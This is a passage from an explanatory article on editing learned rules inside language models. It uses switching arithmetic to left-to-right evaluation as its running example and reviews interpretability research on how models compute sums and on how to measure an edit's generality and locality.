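# Editing Learned Rules and Procedures Inside AI Models

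## What does it mean to edit a rule rather than a fact?

Model editing means changing one chosen thing about a trained AI model and leaving the rest as it was. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Retraining one from scratch to correct a single error would cost far too much, so researchers look for cheaper and narrower changes. Most of their work concerns facts. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) was an early paper to define the task formally. In a typical example from the paper, a model answers "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it should answer "Windhoek" however the question is worded, and its other answers should stay the same.

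Language models also follow rules. Unlike a fact, a rule determines the output for an open-ended set of inputs. Examples include multiplying before adding, making a verb agree with its subject, and not inferring a cause from its effect. A procedure is a rule with several steps. It is much less clear whether anyone can edit rules and procedures as neatly as a fact about a capital city. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the best-known fact editor, states that it did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

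A small example shows most of the difficulties. A model that follows the ordinary order of operations answers 11 to 2+3\*3. The edit should make it work strictly from left to right, so that it adds first and answers 15.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. The prompt "2+3\*3=" might be split into six tokens, and the model then predicts the seventh.

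Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation as a series of additions to a running total. First the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Then come the layers, often dozens of them, each with an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron). Both parts read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues,

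$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds there and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's most likely next output.

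Attention moves information between positions, which lets the model copy information about the digits and operators forward to the "=", where it must predict the answer. Without attention, that prediction could depend only on the "=" itself. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers treat the MLP as a lookup memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the associated content, which is why most fact editors change an MLP.

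All these matrices are weights, which are stored numbers that stay the same for every input once training ends. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The rule "multiplication first" isn't written out in either. If the model has such a rule, it exists as a subset of components and connections that together produce the behaviour, which researchers call a circuit.

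### Three ways of changing a trained model

An activation edit alters a model's internal vectors while it runs. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A common variant adds one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to push the model's behaviour one way. The old behaviour returns when the intervention stops, because the edit never changed the stored model.

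A weight edit is a lasting change to a chosen part of the weights, often a single matrix. The editor may calculate this change directly from a formula. Fine-tuning is a more general method that continues the model's training on new examples, adjusting the weights to make the desired answers more likely. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. It leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition $BA$, giving $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For example, Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used additions of rank 8 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One of the original matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, while its $B$ and $A$ together have only 65,536. The distinction between fine-tuning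 and weight editing is not strict, since researchers also train LoRA additions on a single example and call the result an edit.

### Paraphrases and cases

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Suppose an editor changes the object to Paris. The new answer should then appear under any wording of the question, while other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle. Fact editing has three standard tests, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists as reliability on the edited prompt, generalisation to paraphrases, and locality on unrelated prompts. (The names have drifted. De Cao and colleagues used "reliability" for updating a fact without damaging others, and "generality" for a method that works on models nobody prepared for editing.)

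When an editor changes a fact, every paraphrase of the question has the same right answer, which the editor supplied. A rule applies to different problems, such as 2+3\*3 and 4+5\*2, which have different answers. If the edit makes the model add before multiplying, the model has to produce 18 for 4+5\*2, even though nobody gave it that answer. There are 729 sums of the form $a+b*c$ with numbers from 1 to 9, and nearly a million with numbers up to 99.

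Rules outside arithmetic also cover cases that nobody has listed. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drink-driving penalty that applies to any breath alcohol reading between 0.20% and 0.80%. It covers a driver at 0.56%, although no statute mentions that figure. Editing in the cases one at a time, as separate facts, works badly. When Zhou and colleagues did this to the model LLaMA-2-7B with Meng and colleagues' editor, the success rate fell from 93.33% to 6.44% as the edits accumulated. Even if every edit had succeeded, the unlisted cases would not have changed.

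A rule also comes in several forms that have to agree, and a model could get any one of them right and the others wrong. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) express each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. One of their test cases changes the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The edited model should write the new formula, describe it as the square root of the sum, and give 5 for 16 and 9, where the true geometric mean is 12.

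Then there is the question of where the rule stops. For left-to-right arithmetic the main tests look like this:

| Prompt | Before the edit | After a perfect edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2+3\*3 | 11 | 15 | Edit success |
| 4+5\*2 | 14 | 18 | Generality |
| four plus five times two | 14 | 18 | Generality, in words |
| 4+8/4 | 6 | 3 | Generality, another operator |
| 3\*3+2 | 11 | 11 | Locality |
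| 2+(3\*3) | 11 | 11 | Locality |
| The capital of France | Paris | Paris | Locality |

The row for 3\*3+2 distinguishes between two rules the model might be using. A model that answers 15 to 2+3\*3 and 18 to 4+5\*2 might be working from left to right, or it might always be adding before it multiplies. Both rules give the same answer when the addition comes first, but on 3\*3+2 working left to right gives 11 and adding first gives 15. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, made a change of this kind in the small model Llama 3.2-3B by exchanging selected entries between the activations at the plus sign and the times sign. The sums they present, such as 2+3\*3 and 4+8/4, all put the addition first, so either rule would explain the altered answers. Sums of the form 2+3\*1, which multiply by 1, can't even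 show whether the rule changed, because the old and new rules give the same answer, in this case 5.

The editor must also decide other limits on where the new rule applies. Someone who has four coins and receives five piles of two has fourteen coins under any convention, because the situation determines the grouping, whatever the notation. Python still evaluates 4+5\*2 as 14, so a model that predicts the output of programs should presumably keep the old rule for code. People editing facts rarely have to settle questions like these before they start.

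### Would the model state the new rule?

Suppose the edit works and the model answers 15. If someone then asks it which operation comes first in 2+3\*3, it could easily say "multiplication", because describing a calculation and performing it are separate behaviours. This gap also exists in unedited models. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and one working out its last digit exactly. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

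Agarwal tested this after fine-tuning a model to leave five ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar) out of recipes, using training prompts that never mentioned the rule. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model to list ingredients that it would avoid but a traditional chef would use. The untrained model named an average of only 0.48 of the five, so the drop to 0.16 after training on corrected recipes and 0.07 after training by reward means little. But learning to follow the rule does seem to have brought no ability to list it, and adding twenty training examples in which the model described its own ban did not help. When asked which ingredients it would use for a given dish, however, the model gave answers that matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from each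 ingredient's average.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reports that a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, is enough for a model to describe a behaviour it has learned without being trained to describe it. A single steering vector reproduced the whole effect. The two results may be compatible, since describing a tendency is probably easier than listing five hidden items. But an editor has to test whether a model can describe what it has learned, rather than assume that it can or can't.

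It isn't obvious what the edited model should answer. Perhaps it should say that it works from left to right but that mathematicians multiply first. Agarwal's models did poorly on the equivalent question, about what a professional chef would use. Before training, the model included at least one of the banned ingredients for 93% of dishes. Afterwards it did so for 36% or 14%, depending on the training method. The rule had spread from the model's own behavior to its descriptions of other people's, which is a failure of locality.

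### Formal definitions

*Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu et al., 2026) defines the three requirements for rules of logic, and the definitions carry over to arithmetic with one adjustment. It starts from a reasoning pattern $\pi$, which is a template with placeholders, such as "If A or B, then C. C is false. Is B true?" A substitution $\sigma$ fills the placeholders to give a concrete problem $\pi_\sigma$. If A is uplift, B is erosion and C is steep mountains, the problem is whether erosion shaped a landscape that has no steep mountains. The answer can be true, false, or "N/A" if the premises don't settle it.

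A model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $f_\theta(x)$ to input $x$, and the edit changes its weights to $\theta'$. The editor has a set $\mathcal{D}$ of examples $x_i$ with desired answers $y_i^*$.

- **Edit success:** $f_{\theta'}(x_i) = y_i^*$ for every example in $\mathcal{D}$.
- **Generality:** if $x_i$ has the pattern $\pi$, then $f_{\theta'}(\pi_\sigma) = y_i^*$ for every substitution $\sigma$.
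- **Locality:** $f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of inputs that the original model already answered correctly.

In logic, every instance of a pattern has the same answer, so a model could pass a test of generality just by learning to reply "false" to problems of a certain shape. In arithmetic, the edited model has to calculate the answer because it varies with the numbers. For the pattern $a+b*c$, for example, the target is $(a+b)\times c$.

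The definition of locality works here if "correct" means correct under the new rule. The original model answers 11 to 2+3\*3, which is correct by ordinary arithmetic, so a literal reading would place that sum in $\mathcal{C}$ and forbid the change the editor wants. Under the new rule, $\mathcal{C}$ contains 3\*3+2, 2+(3\*3) and the capital of France, but not 2+3\*3. The definition also sets no condition on inputs the model previously got wrong, so an edit may change those answers in any way. De Cao and colleagues were stricter and wanted to preserve all other predictions, right or wrong, because people who deploy a model may have tested it extensively as it stands.

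No one can check every substitution, so Lei and colleagues measure averages. They fine-tune the model on a single instance $s$ of pattern $i$, which gives weights $\theta^{(i,s)}$, and test it on the other instances of that pattern and on instances of other patterns. If $S_i$ is the set of instances of pattern $i$, the scores for one edit are

$$\text{Generality} = \frac{1}{|S_i|-1}\sum_{x\in S_i\setminus\{s\}} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^{(i,s)}}(x)=y^*(x)\big]$$

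$$\text{Locality} = \underset{j\neq i}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{x\in S_j} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta^{(i,s)}}(x)=y^*(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then average over all the instances that could have served as the example.

### Why pushing harder costs locality

Lei and colleagues repeated such edits with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002. As the rate went up, generality rose and locality fell.

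A rough calculation shows why one should expect this. Let $m(x)$ be the model's margin on input $x$, meaning the score of its present answer minus the score of the answer an edit might push it towards. For 2+3\*3 that is the score of 11 minus the score of 15, and the edit succeeds once the margin drops below zero. One training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla m(x)$, where $\nabla m(x)$ records how the margin responds to each weight. To first order, the margin on any other input $x'$ then falls by

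$$\eta\,\nabla m(x')\cdot\nabla m(x)$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Where it is positive, the answer to $x'$ flips once the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $m(x')/(\nabla m(x')\cdot\nabla m(x))$, so each such input has its own threshold. Raising $\eta$ flips the answer to 4+5\*2, which the editor wants, but at some point it also flips the answer to 3\*3+2. If every sum inside the rule had a lower threshold than every input outside it, some learning rate would give perfect generality and perfect locality. Real edits take several steps and the formula is only an approximation, but the measured trade-off suggests that some inputs outside the rule flip before some sums inside it. Lei and colleagues trace this to circuits that different rules share.

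Editing facts involves the same tension. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one false fact at a time. With ordinary fine-tuning, the new fact carried over to 96.6% of paraphrases, but the model kept the right answer for only 10.3% of neighbouring subjects, down from 83.0% before the edit. When they capped how far any weight could move, the figures were 47.9% and 78.6%. Their own editor reached 99.1% and 78.9%, so the trade-off is not inevitable, at least for facts. Avoiding it took a method that chose where in the network to make the change, as well as how large to make it.

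### Replacing, repairing and switching

Research on editing rules has three different aims, which often go by the same name, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Replacing a rule, as with the altered geometric mean, means making the model follow one that it does not follow now and that may well be false. Researchers like false targets because the unedited model almost never produces them, so an answer that follows the new rule can be attributed to the edit. But a false rule conflicts with other things the model has learned. Under left-to-right evaluation, 2+3\*3 is 15 and 3\*3+2 is 11, so swapping the terms around a plus sign, a step used throughout algebra, can change the result. Fact-editing benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits test for this sort of knock-on effect by checking whether an edit reaches the related facts that should change with it.

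A repair corrects a rule the model gets wrong. In a medical example from Lei and colleagues, a model starts from the premise that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, then wrongly concludes from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm, even though there may be swelling. The correct rule agrees with the rest of what the model has learned, and the model often gets it right already. On the easiest logic problems in their study, the unedited model, Qwen2.5-3B, was correct 60.7% of the time. A generality score of 70% would therefore be a modest gain for a repair but a large one for a replacement that started near zero.

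Switching is the least ambitious of the three, because the model already has both rules and the edit only changes which one it applies. Simple pocket calculators and the programming language Smalltalk work from left to right, so a large model's training text probably contains many examples of that rule. The exchange of activations by Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues may belong here, because it only rearranges material that the model had itself computed. A switch is still useful to anyone who wants the other behaviour, but it is little evidence that the same method could install a rule that is new to the model. An easy way to check for an existing left-to-right rule is to tell the unedited model to work strictly from left to right and see whether it outputs 15.

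## Does a model hold rules of arithmetic that can be changed?

How hard it is to switch a model to left-to-right arithmetic depends on how the model already does arithmetic. If it runs one compact algorithm, a single well-placed change might alter every answer, but if it relies on hundreds of separate tricks, an editor might have to change most of them. Researchers have found both kinds of method in different networks.

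### One algorithm in a small network

The clearest case of a single algorithm comes from a network trained only to do one kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

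It does so by turning numbers into angles, a method that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as rotating points on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network looks up the sine and cosine of this angle for each input. Its attention and MLP parts then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry. With $\theta = w_k a$ for the angle of the first number and $\varphi = w_k b$ for the angle of the second, these are

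$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The sum $\theta+\varphi$ is the angle of $a+b$.

The last matrices give every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum. On any one circle, two wrong candidates come very close, with a cosine of about 0.998. But they are different candidates on different circles, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

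This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by deleting frequencies from the output. Deleting any of the five made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%.

An algorithm this compact should be easy to edit. If the sign of the five sine terms for $b$ were reversed, the first identity would give $\cos(w_k(a-b))$ and the second would give $\sin(w_k(a-b))$, so the network should subtract instead of add for all 12,769 pairs. The altered vector is nearly the one the network already uses for the number $113-b$, so the later steps should handle it normally. This is a prediction from the formula, and the paper doesn't report testing it.

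The network first memorised the training pairs, during its first 1,400 passes through the data. The trigonometric circuit formed over the next 8,000 passes, and training then removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes the sudden jump in test accuracy to this transition. The network answered the training pairs correctly throughout, so an editor can't tell from those answers alone which mechanism is producing them. The sign changes would not work if the network were still relying on memorised answers.

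### Many heuristics in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the result looks much messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. A neuron here is one entry in the vector between an MLP's two matrices.

Llama3-8B answers the prompt "226-68=" by combining small contributions from different neurons, none of which determines the answer, 158, on its own. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, two equal numbers, or results with a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

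For each of the four operators, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. That is 3,200 neurons per operator, and the researchers could match 91% of them to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off every neuron with one type of pattern, accuracy on the problems that pattern covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were important for that operator alone.

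It is hard to see where to start editing a model's arithmetic, because no single term has a sign that could be flipped to turn addition into subtraction, and changing one heuristic affects only some sums. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving it may require different training or architectures, rather than later fixes such as steering the model's activations.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give some reason to be less pessimistic in a follow-up study, *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. They tried to make Llama3-8B give a particular wrong answer, which is much harder than preventing the right one. They began with 320 neurons whose removal cut accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons did no harm. They trained a classifier to predict the last digit of the sum from these neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.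 To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7. The model then answered 137 to 120+16.

Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked 81.4% of the time for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, it worked only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons. The last-digit figure was much lower in other models, at 49.4% for Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% for Llama3-70B.

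A new rule such as "add, then raise the last digit by one" would combine ten of these shifts: 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, with 9 going back to 0. In the results for Llama3-8B, those ten shifts succeed 96.5% of the time on average. The shifts for a rule that raises the last digit by five average only 62.5%.

But whoever applies such a rule can choose the right neurons only if they know which digit the model was about to produce. The edit would therefore consist of ten separate changes and something outside the model to choose among them. The study's most practical result also relied on outside information: the method corrected 213 of the model's 388 wrong last digits, but someone had to supply the correct digit each time.

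### A shared adder

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something closer to the trigonometric algorithm inside a full language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

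The model relies on a set of 28 neurons in layer 18 for much of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues kept these 28 and zeroed every other neuron in that layer's MLP, accuracy was still 86%. The neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum on a circle of a different length: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The circle of length 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of length 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only the two odd-even neurons, the model favoured neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

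Feucht and colleagues' account and the bag of heuristics partly describe the same thing in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that is active for every tenth sum as a remainder heuristic. Feucht and colleagues add evidence that such neurons work together, since the contributions within a cluster sum to a vector that points at the correct angle. Their evidence is narrower, though. It covers addition in one model, with numbers up to 100, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied four operators in four models with results up to 1,000. It seems quite possible that a model has a compact adder for small sums and relies on looser heuristics elsewhere.

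Editing these mechanisms would probably also affect sums written in other ways. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) tested three Llama models on plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons common to all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

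The successful run involved the same numbers, so the copied activations may have carried over the finished answer. Even so, the answer must have been in a form the model could use in the other format. This suggests that an edit to arithmetic in plain sums would also apply to "four plus five times two", which is useful, but that it would be hard to change plain sums while keeping the old arithmetic in Python.

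The mechanism a model learns for arithmetic may depend on incidental choices in its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition develop circular number representations when each number is split into several tokens, because each token of the answer then requires a sum modulo 1,000. When each number is a single token, the result depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. As of October 2026, *Close enough?* (2026) listed several accounts of how language models do arithmetic, including periodic waves, separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and a helix on which the model combines the numbers. An edit designed for one of these mechanisms might fail on a model that adds in another way.

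### Editing an intermediate result

To evaluate 2+3\*3 in left-to-right arithmetic, a model has to determine which operation comes first and use its result in the second, as well as add and multiply. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan traced the general path that information takes through a model during arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2023). According to the summary in *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), early MLPs represent the numbers and operators, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last position, and late MLPs compute the answer there.

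If the model computes an intermediate result, an experimenter may be able to replace it. Matsumoto and colleagues did early work of this kind in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers* (2023), using a transformer that solved simple arithmetic problems. Feucht and colleagues have since done it in a model of ordinary size. They copied part of the residual stream from one prompt's run into another's, a technique called an interchange intervention. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14.

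Copying activations can also show where a mistake arises. The model often gives the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October". When it did, the copied activations still produced the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of trials. In those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, so an editor who tried to repair the adder would be changing the wrong part.

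Feucht and colleagues could also replace the model's sum with one they chose. On a circle of length $T$, the sum $n$ has the angle $2\pi n/T$. They measured the model's position on each relevant circle and moved it to the angle for a different sum $n'$. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well only when they made the new signal ten times as strong as the original, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the sum.

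Setting the sum to 6 changes a value, not a rule, because the answer is then June whatever the question was. Rotating every circle by $2\pi/T$ from its current position would change the rule, because it would add one to any sum without requiring anyone to know the sum in advance. The published experiments steer only towards fixed targets.

Intermediate results don't always matter in sums with several operators. Li and colleagues studied such expressions in four models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To see whether a number was present in the activations, they copied the activations into a neutral expression made of zeros and checked the output. For expressions of the form $(a-b)+(c-d)$, they could recover the two differences 47% and 36% of the time and the final answer 81% of the time. They then disrupted attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within a layer's attention part.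 Disrupting the 32 heads most important to the MLP in layer 33, where the differences mostly appear, lowered these rates to 27%, 21% and 26%. Disrupting the heads most important to layer 36, where the final answer mostly appears, lowered the rate for the final answer to 21% and left the differences intact.

So for this kind of expression the model builds the final answer from the intermediate ones, but Li and colleagues found that dependence only for some kinds. They also found that the model uses different heads for different operators. One matters for addition and subtraction but has no useful effect on multiplication, while another is specific to multiplication. A general change to the order of operations would have to take effect across all of these.

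The same study provides modest evidence that a rule can be repaired through its components. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on short expressions, built up in two or three rounds, and gave the most important components higher learning rates. They then tested the models on longer expressions, built up in four to seven rounds. With four rounds, accuracy was 45% before training, 77% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86% with their method. With seven, it was 15%, 22% and 33%. The training made the models better at rules they already followed, so the results are little evidence of whether the same components could learn a different rule.

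### An attempt to change the order of operations

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, whose exchange of activations came up earlier, studied the order of operations directly in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2-3B. Their prompts contain three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators, one of them + or − and the other \* or /. They wrote these in six layouts, four with brackets and two without, and kept only expressions whose intermediate and final results are positive whole numbers. The model correctly answered 4,401 of the resulting 8,547 prompts, just over half.

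The rest of the study uses only those 4,401. The paper doesn't break down the other 4,146, so it's unclear how many of the wrong answers were left-to-right answers. If many were, the model would already contain the rival rule, and an edit would only have to switch to it.

The researchers first looked for intermediate results with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there, and shows which tokens would score highest. For "2+3\*3=", the intermediate result is 9, which would ideally appear before the answer, 11. The intermediate result appeared in 2,799 cases (63.6%), between layers 16 and 27. It always became the highest-scoring token after an MLP, never directly after attention.

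It is unclear how strict a test that figure reflects. In the methods section, a result counts if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, but the results section describes it as the single highest, which is much stricter. Some intermediate results are also numbers in the prompt. In 2+3\*1, for example, a 3 might appear without the model having multiplied anything. Still, the finding is consistent with that of Li and colleagues, and I see no strong reason to doubt that the model often computes the product first.

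The study also switched off attention in one layer at a time. Without attention in the first layer, layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the sums wrong. The error rates for layers 1, 5 and 7 were 42.2%, 21.1% and 24.2%. Early attention clearly matters for these sums, but removing it would probably ruin performance on most other tasks too, so this result doesn't show where the model works out the order of operations.

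The main experiment is what the researchers call a partial embedding swap. For the prompt "3+4\*5=" it goes like this:

1. Run the model and record the score of 35, the left-to-right answer.
2. Take the activation vectors at the plus sign and the times sign in layer 0, and exchange only their first entries. Run the model again and record how much the score of 35 changes.
3. Undo the exchange and repeat with the second entry, then the third, through all 3,072.
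4. Rank the entries by how much each one raised the score of 35.
5. Exchange the top entry, then the top two together, then the top three, until 35 becomes the model's highest-scoring answer.

The result depends on what the exchanged entries represent. If they represent only the identity of the operators, the two signs swap and the model processes the expression as 3\*4+5. If they represent the grouping, the signs stay where they are and the order of operations changes.

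| What the swap does | 3+4\*5 | 2+3\*3 | 4+8/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Makes the model work from left to right | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Makes the operators trade places | 17 | 9 | 4.5 |

The paper shows the swap working on 2+3\*3 and 4+8/4. Getting 15 rather than 9 for the first is weak evidence that the entries carry the grouping, because the procedure selected those entries for producing 15.

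### Order of operations, or a push towards one number?

A rough calculation shows how much this selection could achieve by itself. Let $s_t$ be the score of some answer $t$, let $h_+$ and $h_*$ be the vectors at the two operators, and let $d_e$ be entry $e$ of $h_*$ minus entry $e$ of $h_+$. Exchanging that entry adds $d_e$ at the plus sign and subtracts it at the times sign. To first order, the score of $t$ changes by

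$$\Delta_e(t) \approx d_e\left(\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h_{+,e}} - \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h_{*,e}}\right)$$

This expression does not involve the order of operations. For any answer $t$, some entries will raise its score and others will lower it. Suppose the 3,072 changes were independent random numbers, averaging zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Exchanging all of them would typically move the score by about $55\sigma$, up or down. Exchanging only the ones that raise the score would raise it by about $1{,}200\sigma$, some 22 times as much. Real changes are neither independent nor exactly additive, but a search like this could still push the model a long way towards a chosen number.

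However, the exchange happens at the operators in the first layer, with 27 layers still to come, so it can't set the output to "35" directly and has to work through the model's own processing. Running the same search with 36 as the target would be a simple check. If the model can be pushed to 36 about as easily as to 35, then reaching 35 is not evidence about precedence.

The paper also gives no success rate. It reports changing the top answer "in multiple instances", but not how many sums were tried or how many entries a typical sum needed. Each sum gets its own ranking, so the published results show only that edits succeeded in an unknown share of cases, and they don't measure generality or locality. The pseudocode in the appendix also gives the ordinary answer as the target, while the main text gives the left-to-right one. Followed literally, the pseudocode would rank entries by how much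 they raise 23, which the model already gives. This is probably a labelling slip, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which target was used.

### What the probe could be reading

The study's other main evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The probe takes the vector at an operator in layer 0 and predicts whether that operation comes first or second. It scored 100% on the test set, which Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the model represents precedence.

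A perfect score is actually suspicious. In a model like Llama, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Compare 2\*(3+4) with 2\*3+4. At the times sign the model has read "2\*" in both cases, so the two vectors are identical. But the multiplication comes second in one expression and first in the other, and no classifier can be right about both. (The exception is if the prompts had no spaces and the tokenizer merged "\*(" into one token. The probe could then read the bracket directly.)

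The six layouts have two operators each, which makes twelve kinds of case. In ten of them, the tokens so far determine the label. The other two are this ambiguous pair. If all twelve were equally common, the best possible score would be 11 out of 12, or about 92%. So the probe's data probably left out one of the pair, or a merged token revealed the label. The paper's examples are (2+3)\*4 and (2\*3)+4, where the first operator written is also the first applied. On data like that, a probe could score 100% just by detecting the bracket or the operator's position.

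A random split into training and test prompts will also put identical vectors in both sets, because the vector at the first operator depends only on the prompt's beginning, such as "(2+". Nine numbers, four operators and an optional bracket give at most 72 such beginnings, shared among thousands of prompts. The score for first operators therefore mostly reflects recall.

The model must still represent the order of operations somewhere, since it gets many of these sums right. But the same limit applies to the swap. In 3+4\*5, the vector at the plus sign can't depend on the times sign that follows it, so it can't record that this addition must come after the multiplication. The two vectors can differ in which operator they represent, its position and what came before it. The model would have to work out precedence from those differences later.

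### A test on unseen sums

An easy experiment would settle whether exchanging entries changes the rule the model follows or only pushes it towards one number. Researchers would choose the entries using one group of sums, then exchange those same entries in sums they had not used to make the choice. For 6+2\*7, the ordinary answer is 20, the left-to-right answer is 56, and swapping the operators gives 19. If the exchange produced 56 here, and the left-to-right answer on most other unseen sums, a push towards one number could not be the explanation, because the entries would not have been chosen to produce those answers. Researchers would compare the results with those from random entries and from entries selected to produce an arbitrary number such as 36.

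The test should also include sums like 3\*3+2, to rule out a model that always adds first. Bracketed sums should keep their usual answers.

It would also help to increase the number of entries exchanged until all 3,072 are included. Exchanging all of them before the first layer's attention is equivalent to swapping the two signs in the prompt, so the answer of a model that gets both sums right must change from 23 to 17 as more entries are exchanged. If the model answered 35 somewhere in between, and exchanging the same entries had the same effect on every sum, that would be good evidence that grouping can be changed separately from the operators. If this happened only when someone picked new entries for each sum, the method would have found a separate way to produce each wrong answer.

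## Can rules of grammar or code, or the task itself, be switched?

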